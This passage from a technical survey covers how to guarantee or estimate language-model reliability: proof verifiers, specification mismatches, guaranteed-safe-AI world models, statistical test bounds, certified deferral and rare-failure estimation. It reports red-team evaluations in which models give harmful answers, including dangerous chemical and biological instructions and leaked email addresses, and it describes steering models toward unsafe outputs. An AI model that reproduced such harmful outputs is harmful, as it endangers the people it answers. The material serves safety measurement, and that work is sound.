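In one set of runs on the 40 multi-round cases, Sol failed eight cases despite finding the right method, and Terra failed seven in the same way. Mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools were common. The pass rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary problems, because Shu and colleagues kept only cases that at least one weaker model had failed. That selection does not affect the soundness error, which holds for each case separately.

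*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* deals with proofs about single answers. In the later *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), a model's owner proves statistical claims about the whole model to a verifier.

### From the formal statement to the intended one

A proof assistant shows that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what the user meant. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) have a person compare the assumptions and conclusion of the Lean version with the original. They think mismatches are rare but would be very hard to catch, because people tend to trust a proof once a proof assistant has accepted it. The comparison also takes time. Le Duc and Liberti announced that their system had solved almost a third of 66 open conjectures, but opened the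 paper with a warning not to take any of its proofs as correct yet, because formalizing them was taking much longer than expected.

The same difficulty arises when the formal statement describes what a program should do. Suppose a program has to sort every third number in a list, starting with the first, and leave the others in place. For the list 5, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9, 4, the right output is 2, 1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. A formal description needs three conditions:

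- The output contains the same numbers as the input.
- The numbers in the other positions have not moved.
- The numbers in every third position are in ascending order.

If the first condition is missing, the output 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0 also satisfies the description. A proof assistant could then certify a program that replaces every third number with zero.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, took this task from a collection of 164 programming problems, which they used to measure how well six models write such descriptions. To pass, a description had to accept the correct outputs in all the test cases, an average of about 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong outputs. A model had to prove each acceptance in Rocq, another proof assistant. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems (28%), and the worst,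 DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on two.

Fewer than 72% of the best model's descriptions may have been wrong, because a correct description also fails the test if no model proves that it accepts the right outputs. Yang and colleagues ran the acceptance part of the test on descriptions that experts had written and checked, and the best prover among the six models succeeded on only 50 of the 164. Weak proving may therefore account for most of the failures. The models also date from late 2025 or earlier, and EasyProver's results suggest that newer models prove much more. How often models write wrong descriptions remains uncertain, and any rate from this study is measured rather than proved, because the study compares descriptions with test cases.

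Proofs about software can depend on a second translation, from the program into the proof assistant's language. For the AEGIS statements in the EasyProver study, Ganguly and colleagues had a model write programs in Rust, and another tool translated them into Lean. The researchers ran both versions on test inputs to check that they behaved alike, and 2,045 of 2,356 programs passed every stage of the process. The proofs are about the Lean versions, so a user who runs the Rust program relies on the tests for evidence that the proof applies to it.

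A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Amit and colleagues assume that a person has proved the verifier's soundness error from its specification, but the code may not follow the specification, as happened in several of the libraries that Albrecht and colleagues examined. A kernel is easier to inspect than a language model because it is small, and anyone can recheck an accepted proof on another machine, but neither inspection nor rechecking proves that the kernel has no bugs.

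### Tasks without a verifier

Most requests to language models have no exactly defined right answer, so no program can check the responses with a known soundness error. Even subjects close to mathematics can lack a working verifier. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) reports that researchers do not yet routinely formalize the objects of economic theory, such as equilibria and incentives. Koren replaces the kernel with a second model that tries to refute the first one's claims, along with numerical simulations and a list of unproved steps. On the one problem he tried, the two models caught three of their own false claims, while a single model working alone produced the most polished but least checked text. Such methods find errors but give no bound on how many they miss.

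An interactive proof loses its guarantee when the verifier is a second language model. More rounds of questioning reliably lower the error only if each round has an independent chance of exposing a flaw, and a model that lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw in the first round will probably still lack it in later ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests a setup in which one language model questions another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers that the verifying model accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

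People have limits as verifiers too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier guarantee for conversations between a person and a model assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds.

### Proofs about harm in the physical world

Some researchers want to use formal verification to limit the harm an AI system can do. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. It has three parts:

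- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For example, an AI system might control how much water a dam releases. The world model would calculate the water level from rainfall and releases. The specification might require the chance of overflow to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier would reject any plan without a proof that it meets this limit, so the operator would not have to trust the system that wrote the plan.

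Checking such proofs can take little computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes, as a tool for AI safety, a type of interactive proof in which the verifier's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. An honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, and soundness holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. But the proof must still be of an exact mathematical claim.

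In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson's main objection to the wider programme is that a proof can only be about a mathematical model, never about the physical world. The harms that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which he considers far too complex to model with the necessary precision. Even perfect equations would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and these are often unavailable. A certificate for a machine also covers only the machine as described, so someone would have to inspect the real one to confirm that it matches the description.

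A simple inequality shows how much depends on the world model:

probability of harm in the world ≤ probability of harm in the model + d

Here d is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in the real world. If the proof shows that the probability of overflow in the model is at most one in a million, but d could be as high as 1%, the limit for the real dam is 1.0001%, almost all of which comes from d. Engineers have to estimate d by comparing the model with observations, and no proof inside the model can reduce it.

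Dalrymple and colleagues accept this dependence, since they define the guarantee relative to the world model. The disagreement is therefore about how good such models can become. Defenders of the proposal can answer that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it overstates the risk. For the dam, engineers could assume more rain than has ever fallen there and gates that open more slowly than the real ones. If the model overstates the probability of overflow for every plan, the proved limit also holds for the real dam, without the added d. But engineers would still need rainfall records and gate inspections to support the claim that the model overstates the risk.

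This reply is convincing for a dam because only a few quantities matter and engineers know which direction is cautious. It is even more convincing for computer systems, because a rule about which commands a program may issue needs hardly any model of the physical world. It is much weaker for a chatbot with millions of users. A warning about a drug's side effects may protect one reader and lead another to stop a treatment they need, so a world model would have to predict how each reader would respond before anyone could say which answer was cautious.

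## Bounds computed from a sample of test results

When no program can check a system's answers, people can still grade a sample of them, and the number of failures in the sample limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. The calculation needs no account of how the system works, so it covers a chatbot as easily as a program that sorts numbers. It depends on three conditions:

- The testers draw each input independently from a stated distribution.
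- The system stays the same throughout and carries nothing over from one test to the next.
- The grader, meaning the person or program that decides whether an output is a failure, decides correctly.

### From a count of failures to a limit

Suppose a system fails k of n tests. The higher its true failure rate, the lower the chance of seeing k or fewer failures. The rate at which that chance drops to 5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it still works when failures are rare or absent.

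The case of no failures is easy to calculate by hand. If the failure rate is p, all n tests succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is at most one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Each failure raises the number of tests needed.

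| Failures seen | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Tests needed to show at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.70 million |

Testers must fix the number of tests in advance. If they plan 300,000 and add more whenever a failure turns up, they give a bad system extra chances to pass. A good system can also miss the target by bad luck. A system that fails once in a million tests on average, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests.

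The 95% confidence level applies to the test method rather than to any one system. A system that fails more than once in 100,000 tries on average has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300,000 tests. The share of such systems among those that pass depends on how common they were among the systems tested. The same is true of composite numbers that pass a primality test.

Grading mistakes affect the limit. If a grader notices only half of failures, 300,000 tests without a reported failure support a limit of one in 50,000. A grader who wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 would report about 300 failures for a perfect system in the same number of tests, giving a limit of about one in 900.

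### The reliability that life-critical software needs

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that testing could never establish the reliability people expect of software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such software doesn't wear out, and its response to a given input is right or wrong from the start, but it fails at unpredictable times because its inputs come from the outside world.

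The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The table shows how long testers should expect to wait for one failure.

| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
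| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, 10,000 copies of the system would each have to run for about 342 years without a failure to show that it meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies of such systems.

They also considered whether other evidence could replace most of this testing. Programmers find and fix bugs as they test, so one could extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. In one program, it fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

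Running several versions of a program and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower requirements or give up on establishing reliability by experiment.

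Language models are easier to test in some ways. An operator can run thousands of copies at once, and a chatbot doesn't have to produce ten correct outputs every second, as flight software does. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.32 years of testing could show that a system with only one input a day meets the same requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second.

For a chatbot, the main obstacle is grading. If a person needs one minute per answer, grading 300,000 answers takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion graded answers, or 25,000 working years. A limit of one in 1,000 needs only 3,000 tests without a failure, or 50 hours of grading. Testing can therefore support modest claims, which are enough for many uses of language models.

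### Whose failure rate the tests measure

A bound computed from test results applies to the distribution the tests were drawn from, and users' requests may differ from it. Reliability engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in actual use its operational profile. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that one model can have different failure rates for different users, because they give it different tasks and may disagree about what counts as a failure.

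Many tests are designed to find faults rather than to estimate a failure rate, so developers choose difficult or suspicious cases for them. Zhao distinguishes this from acceptance testing, which samples cases as they would occur in use.

The number of faults is also a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

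Zhao illustrates acceptance testing with an imaginary customer-support service that answers billing questions. Each test is a whole conversation about a billing dispute, and it fails if the service gives seriously wrong advice, reveals private account information or falsely reports that it has settled the dispute. The operator accepts the service only if the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is below 2.5%.

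In Zhao's example, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper limit is 2.9%, so the operator should not accept the service. Twelve failures in 667 conversations would give these figures. The true rate could still be below 2.5%, and a larger sample might show that it is. For example, 27 failures in 1,500 conversations would give the same estimate but an upper limit just under 2.5%.

Such a test is valid only if the conversations resemble real ones in wording as well as subject. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues with LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta. Changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning moved the model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. If testers write every billing question in the same neat style, they may miss failures that customers would run into.

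Conversations can also be related to one another, for example when many customers complain about the same outage. Suppose 2,000 test conversations come in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between failures in the same group. They then provide about as much information as 690 independent conversations, according to the survey formula that Bay and Yearick apply to repeated answers. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the limit too low.

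The result also applies only to the version of the service that was tested. The failure rate can change if there is a new model, a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or a change in the documents the service searches or in who the customers are. A limit for ordinary customers doesn't cover attackers, who look for inputs that make the service fail.

An operator may not know the profile well enough to sample from it. Records of past use can miss rare but important requests, and privacy rules restrict what an operator may keep. Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles when the exact frequencies are unknown. The overall proposal is a research agenda that nobody has fully tested yet.

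### Predicting a run of tasks without a failure

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model called HIP-LLM. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a language model completes its next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile. For a single task, this is one minus the failure rate.

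If the failure rate f were known, reliability would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Since it isn't, HIP-LLM uses Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before testing, and the test results then update it. In the simplest case, the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees N tests without a failure. Writing θ for the probability of success on one task, the probability that the next n tasks also succeed is

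∫θ^(N+n) dθ / ∫θ^N dθ = (N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean tests, the next 100 tasks will all succeed with a probability of 91%. For the next 1,000 tasks the probability is only 50%, and for the next 10,000 it is 9%. A user who wants a long run without failures therefore needs a test much longer than that run.

These figures depend on the prior, and reasonable assessors may choose different ones. HIP-LLM therefore repeats the calculation for a set of priors and reports the range of results. Suppose a model fails 2 of 100 tests. One assessor's prior is equivalent to one earlier failure and nine successes, which gives an estimated failure rate of 3/110, or 2.7%. Another's is equivalent to one failure and 99 successes, which gives 3/200, or 1.5%. The choice would hardly matter with 200 failures in 10,000 tests, because their estimates would be 2.01%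 and 1.99%.

HIP-LLM also divides tasks into domains, such as programming, and each domain into smaller groups. Results for one group influence the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when a group has few tests. The operational profile determines how much each group counts towards the overall estimate.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this with four models on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. They had no records of real use, so they chose the task mixes themselves. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, which has high-school multiple-choice reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. Weighting these results by three of the mixes gives the following failure rates.

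| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples across these mixes without any change to the model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rises by about half. An error in the assumed profile therefore matters much more for GPT-4o.

The researchers also simulated a system whose true success rate was 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while three simpler Bayesian methods gave estimates between 57.5% and 58.0%. HIP-LLM was therefore no more accurate, but its range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

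HIP-LLM applies only when each task starts in a fresh session. It excludes long conversations in which the model's earlier replies influence later ones, and agents that carry information from one task to the next. A model that misreads a document early in a session may repeat the mistake in every later answer, so failures can cluster.

In an extreme case, the tasks in a session either all succeed or all fail. Twenty sessions of 50 tasks each, all without a failure, then count as only 20 independent tests. They support an upper limit of about 14% on the failure rate, whereas 1,000 independent tests without a failure would support 0.3%.

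*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such sessions. It assumes that a session is in one of several hidden states, each with its own probability of success. After every task the session may move to another state, and the statistical model estimates the probability of each move from the order of successes and failures. A run of failures, for instance, suggests that the session has entered a state with a low probability of success. The paper's experiments with Claude and OpenAI models suggest that ignoring the dependence between results can make reliability estimates overconfident. The statistical model assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay constant.

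### Prompts drawn from a distribution the assessor defines

An assessor who doesn't know what users will ask can define a distribution of prompts and draw from it at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for this purpose. The assessor represents possible situations as a graph, and the program turns randomly chosen parts of it into prompts.

To test conversations about dangerous subjects, for example, a tester can build a graph in which each point is a harmful question and lines join questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph gives a conversation that moves from one question to a related one. After many such conversations, the tester counts those with harmful replies and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate lower and upper limits on how often such conversations occur.

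This kind of test is the most like a primality test. The assessor's random number generator makes the draws independent, so the limits require no assumption about how users behave. But no theorem like Rabin's limits the result in advance. A comparable test of the composite number 221 would draw 300 bases, find that 8 of them make 221 look prime, and conclude with 95% confidence that at most 4.8% of all bases do. That limit is tighter than Rabin's 25%, but it applies only to 221 and has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Rabin's limit is certain and covers every composite above 4.

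Chaudhary and colleagues applied Lumos to driving scenes and private data. They tested Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, on scenes where a car has to turn right in the rain. They found with high confidence that it gives wrong or unsafe responses to such scenes at least 90% of the time.

One test of privacy sampled prompts designed to make Qwen-3 (4B) reveal email addresses. It combined the sampling with BEAVER, the program that considers all of a model's possible answers to one prompt and bounds the probability that the answer breaks a rule. The result therefore accounts for randomness in both the prompts and the answers. With 95% confidence, the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address on a prompt from this distribution.

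The assessors chose the distributions to be difficult, so neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary use. If hostile prompts like these made up 1% of an email assistant's traffic, they would contribute at least 0.24 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Finding their actual share would require observing users. Even without that share, the result is useful because a developer who sees a failure rate of 24% or 90% in a situation that could plausibly occur has reason to fix the model.

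Chaudhary and colleagues say that statistical bounds of this kind are the strongest guarantees attainable for language models in real use. Proofs from the weights don't scale to large models, and outsiders can't see the weights of many commercial ones. Their claim is reasonable for broad properties such as safe driving advice. But when a task has an exact definition of a right answer, a verifier gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds for each accepted answer regardless of the prompt.

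### Letting the model decline

Labelled questions, whose right answers are known, can also show an operator when a model shouldn't commit itself to a single answer. One method, conformal prediction, lets the system return several possible answers and guarantees how often the right one is among them. For multiple-choice questions and a guarantee of 90%, it can work as follows:

1. Take 199 labelled questions and give every option a score that is higher the less probable the model considers it.
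2. List the scores of the 199 right answers from lowest to highest, and use the 180th as a cut-off.
3. For a new question, return every option that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same distribution as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. At least 180 of those places are at or below the cut-off, so the score will be too at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, but a poor one may have to return every option to reach 90%.

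When users need a single answer, the system can instead answer the questions on which it is confident and pass the rest to a person. The operator then wants a limit on the failure rate among the questions it does answer. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tests a way to get one from a model that states a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer:

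1. Ask the model 200 labelled questions and record its answers and stated confidences.
2. Treat each confidence value that occurs as a possible threshold, and count the answers and errors at or above it.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate for each threshold.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose limit is within the permitted error rate. If there is none, pass every question to a person.

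The more thresholds there are to choose from, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Shen therefore divides the 5% risk of a false limit equally among them, much as a compression bound divides the risk among possible models.

The study covers eleven small models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The models answered school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

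At a permitted error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 model-benchmark combinations received a certificate. The last two columns come from separate test questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination received a certificate at a permitted error rate of 10%, partly because the number of labelled questions was small. If there are 20 possible thresholds and all 200 answers lie above the chosen threshold, a 10% certificate allows at most 8 errors, or 4%. The most accurate combination had an error rate of 8.2% on the test questions, and at that rate a 10% certificate would take roughly 2,200 labelled questions.

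A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that a model errs too often. Gemma3-12B was wrong on only 10.8% of the ARC test questions, yet it did not receive a certificate even at 20%.

The models' stated confidences were also a poor guide to their errors. The median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both benchmarks, including models that did no better than guessing. Shen measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The smallest models were close to the 50% expected by chance, and the largest reached only 63–66%. Rescaling the confidences can make them match the model's accuracy more closely, but it doesn't change their order, so it cannot help a threshold separate right answers from wrong ones.

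A certificate also assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the 200 labelled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose thresholds for a 20% error rate on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA. Some of the models had no certificate on ARC, so Shen chose their thresholds using only the error rate observed there.

| Model | TruthfulQA questions answered | Errors among answers |
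|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

All five models exceeded the 20% limit. Rescaling the confidences separately for each benchmark lowered Gemma3-12B's error rate to 20.9%, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. For Llama3.1-8B, rescaling made no real difference. Qwen2.5-7B had a certificate on ARC, and its 30.8% error rate on TruthfulQA doesn't contradict that certificate, which covers only questions like those in ARC. An operator who can't adjust a certificate for the shift needs new labelled examples for each new kind of question. When Shen used 200 examples from TruthfulQA, only one of the eleven models qualified.

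## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A model that fails once in ten million answers will fail about 100 times in a billion uses. A test of 300,000 answers has a 97% chance of showing no failures. By the rule of three, the operator could then say only that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, which allows 10,000 failures in a billion uses.

Several methods are meant to estimate failure rates far below what such a test can detect. They direct the test towards likely failures, extrapolate from inputs that almost caused a failure, or calculate the rate from the model's internal activity. Each replaces some of the testing with an assumption.

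### Testing likely failures more often

Suppose a billing assistant makes mistakes only on questions about leap days. These make up one question in 1,000, and the assistant gets 5% of them wrong, so its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of showing no failures.

Importance sampling draws suspicious inputs more often and then gives them less weight. If half of the 1,000 test questions are about leap days, such questions are 500 times as common in the test as in use. Each failure on one of them therefore counts as 1/500 of a failure. About 25 of the 500 leap-day questions will fail, which gives an estimate of

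25 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 0.005%

An ordinary test would need 500,000 questions to find 25 failures. In general, a failure on input x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, where p(x) is the input's probability in use and q(x) is its probability in the test. Averaged over many tests, the estimate equals the true failure rate if the test can include every input on which the model can fail.

The tester in this example already knew which questions were suspicious. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a program to find them. Engineers call a reliability of 99.999% "five nines", which means at most one failure in 100,000. The study used nine templates based on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each template has blanks for names and numbers, which produce about 100,000 versions of the problem. The model answers each version several times, and a failure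 is a wrong majority vote. The program works as follows:

1. Fill in the blanks at random, with every value equally likely, and run the model.
2. Collect the problems on which the vote was wrong.
3. For each blank, calculate how common each value is among these failures, after weighting them as above. Move the probability of drawing each value a tenth of the way towards that share.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
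5. Draw the final test mostly from the new probabilities but partly from the original ones, and weight the failures.

If a tenth of the final test is sampled using the original probabilities, no failure can have a weight above 10. This keeps a single unexpected failure from dominating the estimate.

The method saves work only if failures cluster, and in this study they often did. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, and 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on that template came from problems in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In another template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

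The table shows how many times fewer runs importance sampling needed than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision, counting each vote as one run.

| Model and template | 4 answers per vote | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

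Using more answers per vote usually increased the savings, since voting removes only the scattered errors. On template 4, Gemini's failures were more common (2.59% with 16 answers per vote) and less clustered, so the method saved nothing.

On template 0, with 16 answers per vote, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. All three models would look nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark, yet Qwen failed more than twice as often as gpt-oss-20b. Even the lowest rate is about 25 times the 0.001% maximum for five nines (99.999%) reliability.

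Some combinations of model and template produced no failures in a million votes. For these, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053% at 99% confidence, which meets the five-nines standard. But this limit comes from ordinary counting, because importance sampling uses failures found in the first step to adjust the probabilities, and there were none. The million votes also reused stored answers, 16 to 40 per problem, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh votes.

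### Rare answers to a single prompt

Failures can also be rare because a model only occasionally answers a given prompt badly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. It compared the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token with 10,000 answers drawn at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

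| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the last column would show about 63% even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

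Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a direction associated with harmful answers to the model's internal activity. They weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

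Long answers make the weights unstable, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.05 for each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore let the unsafe version write only the beginning of some answers, and the original model writes the rest, where every ratio is 1.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate much smaller probabilities. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while keeping it close enough to the original that the weights stay stable. The training score rises as the copy gets closer to producing the event, so training doesn't require an example of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion.

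For one type of event with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With GPT-2 and 128 answers per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million might therefore be estimated at anywhere from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. That range is wide, but 128 ordinary answers would almost certainly not contain the event.

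Other methods don't need a modified model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activity. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) generates answers by making small edits and accepting or rejecting each one. When Yang and colleagues tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that also relies on small edits, it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

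A failure probability estimated for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An operator therefore also needs to know how these probabilities vary across prompts.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A query that produces no harmful answer in a test may still have a small probability of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries. For a particular harmful sentence, the model's own token probabilities give the exact chance that it will write that sentence, however small. The forecast has four steps:

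1. Draw a set of test queries and measure the probability p that each one leads to the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and compare each with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to smaller shares.

The line's value at a share of one in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. A straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The forecast assumes that the probabilities follow this pattern and that the ten worst test queries are extreme enough to reveal it.

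A simplified example uses two measured points instead of ten. When each probability is written as 10 to a negative exponent, the size of the exponent on the fitted line shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it falls from 8 to 6, a reduction of a quarter, and the forecasts reduce it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase.

| Worst query among | Probability of a harmful answer | Basis |
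|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

The further the line extends, the more a small difference in the test results changes the forecast. If the second measurement had been one in 2.5 million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 12,500 instead of one in 2,400.

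Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a set probability of revealing a key word, and the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whereas their method fits a line to the ten highest.

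| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

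The method also worked in a more realistic test, where Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key word for the substance. They used hundreds of answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku to estimate each query's probability of producing such an answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would do so more than half the time. Angell and colleagues have since combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate each query's probability and extreme value theory to predict the average and worst results on new queries.

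### Estimates from internal activity

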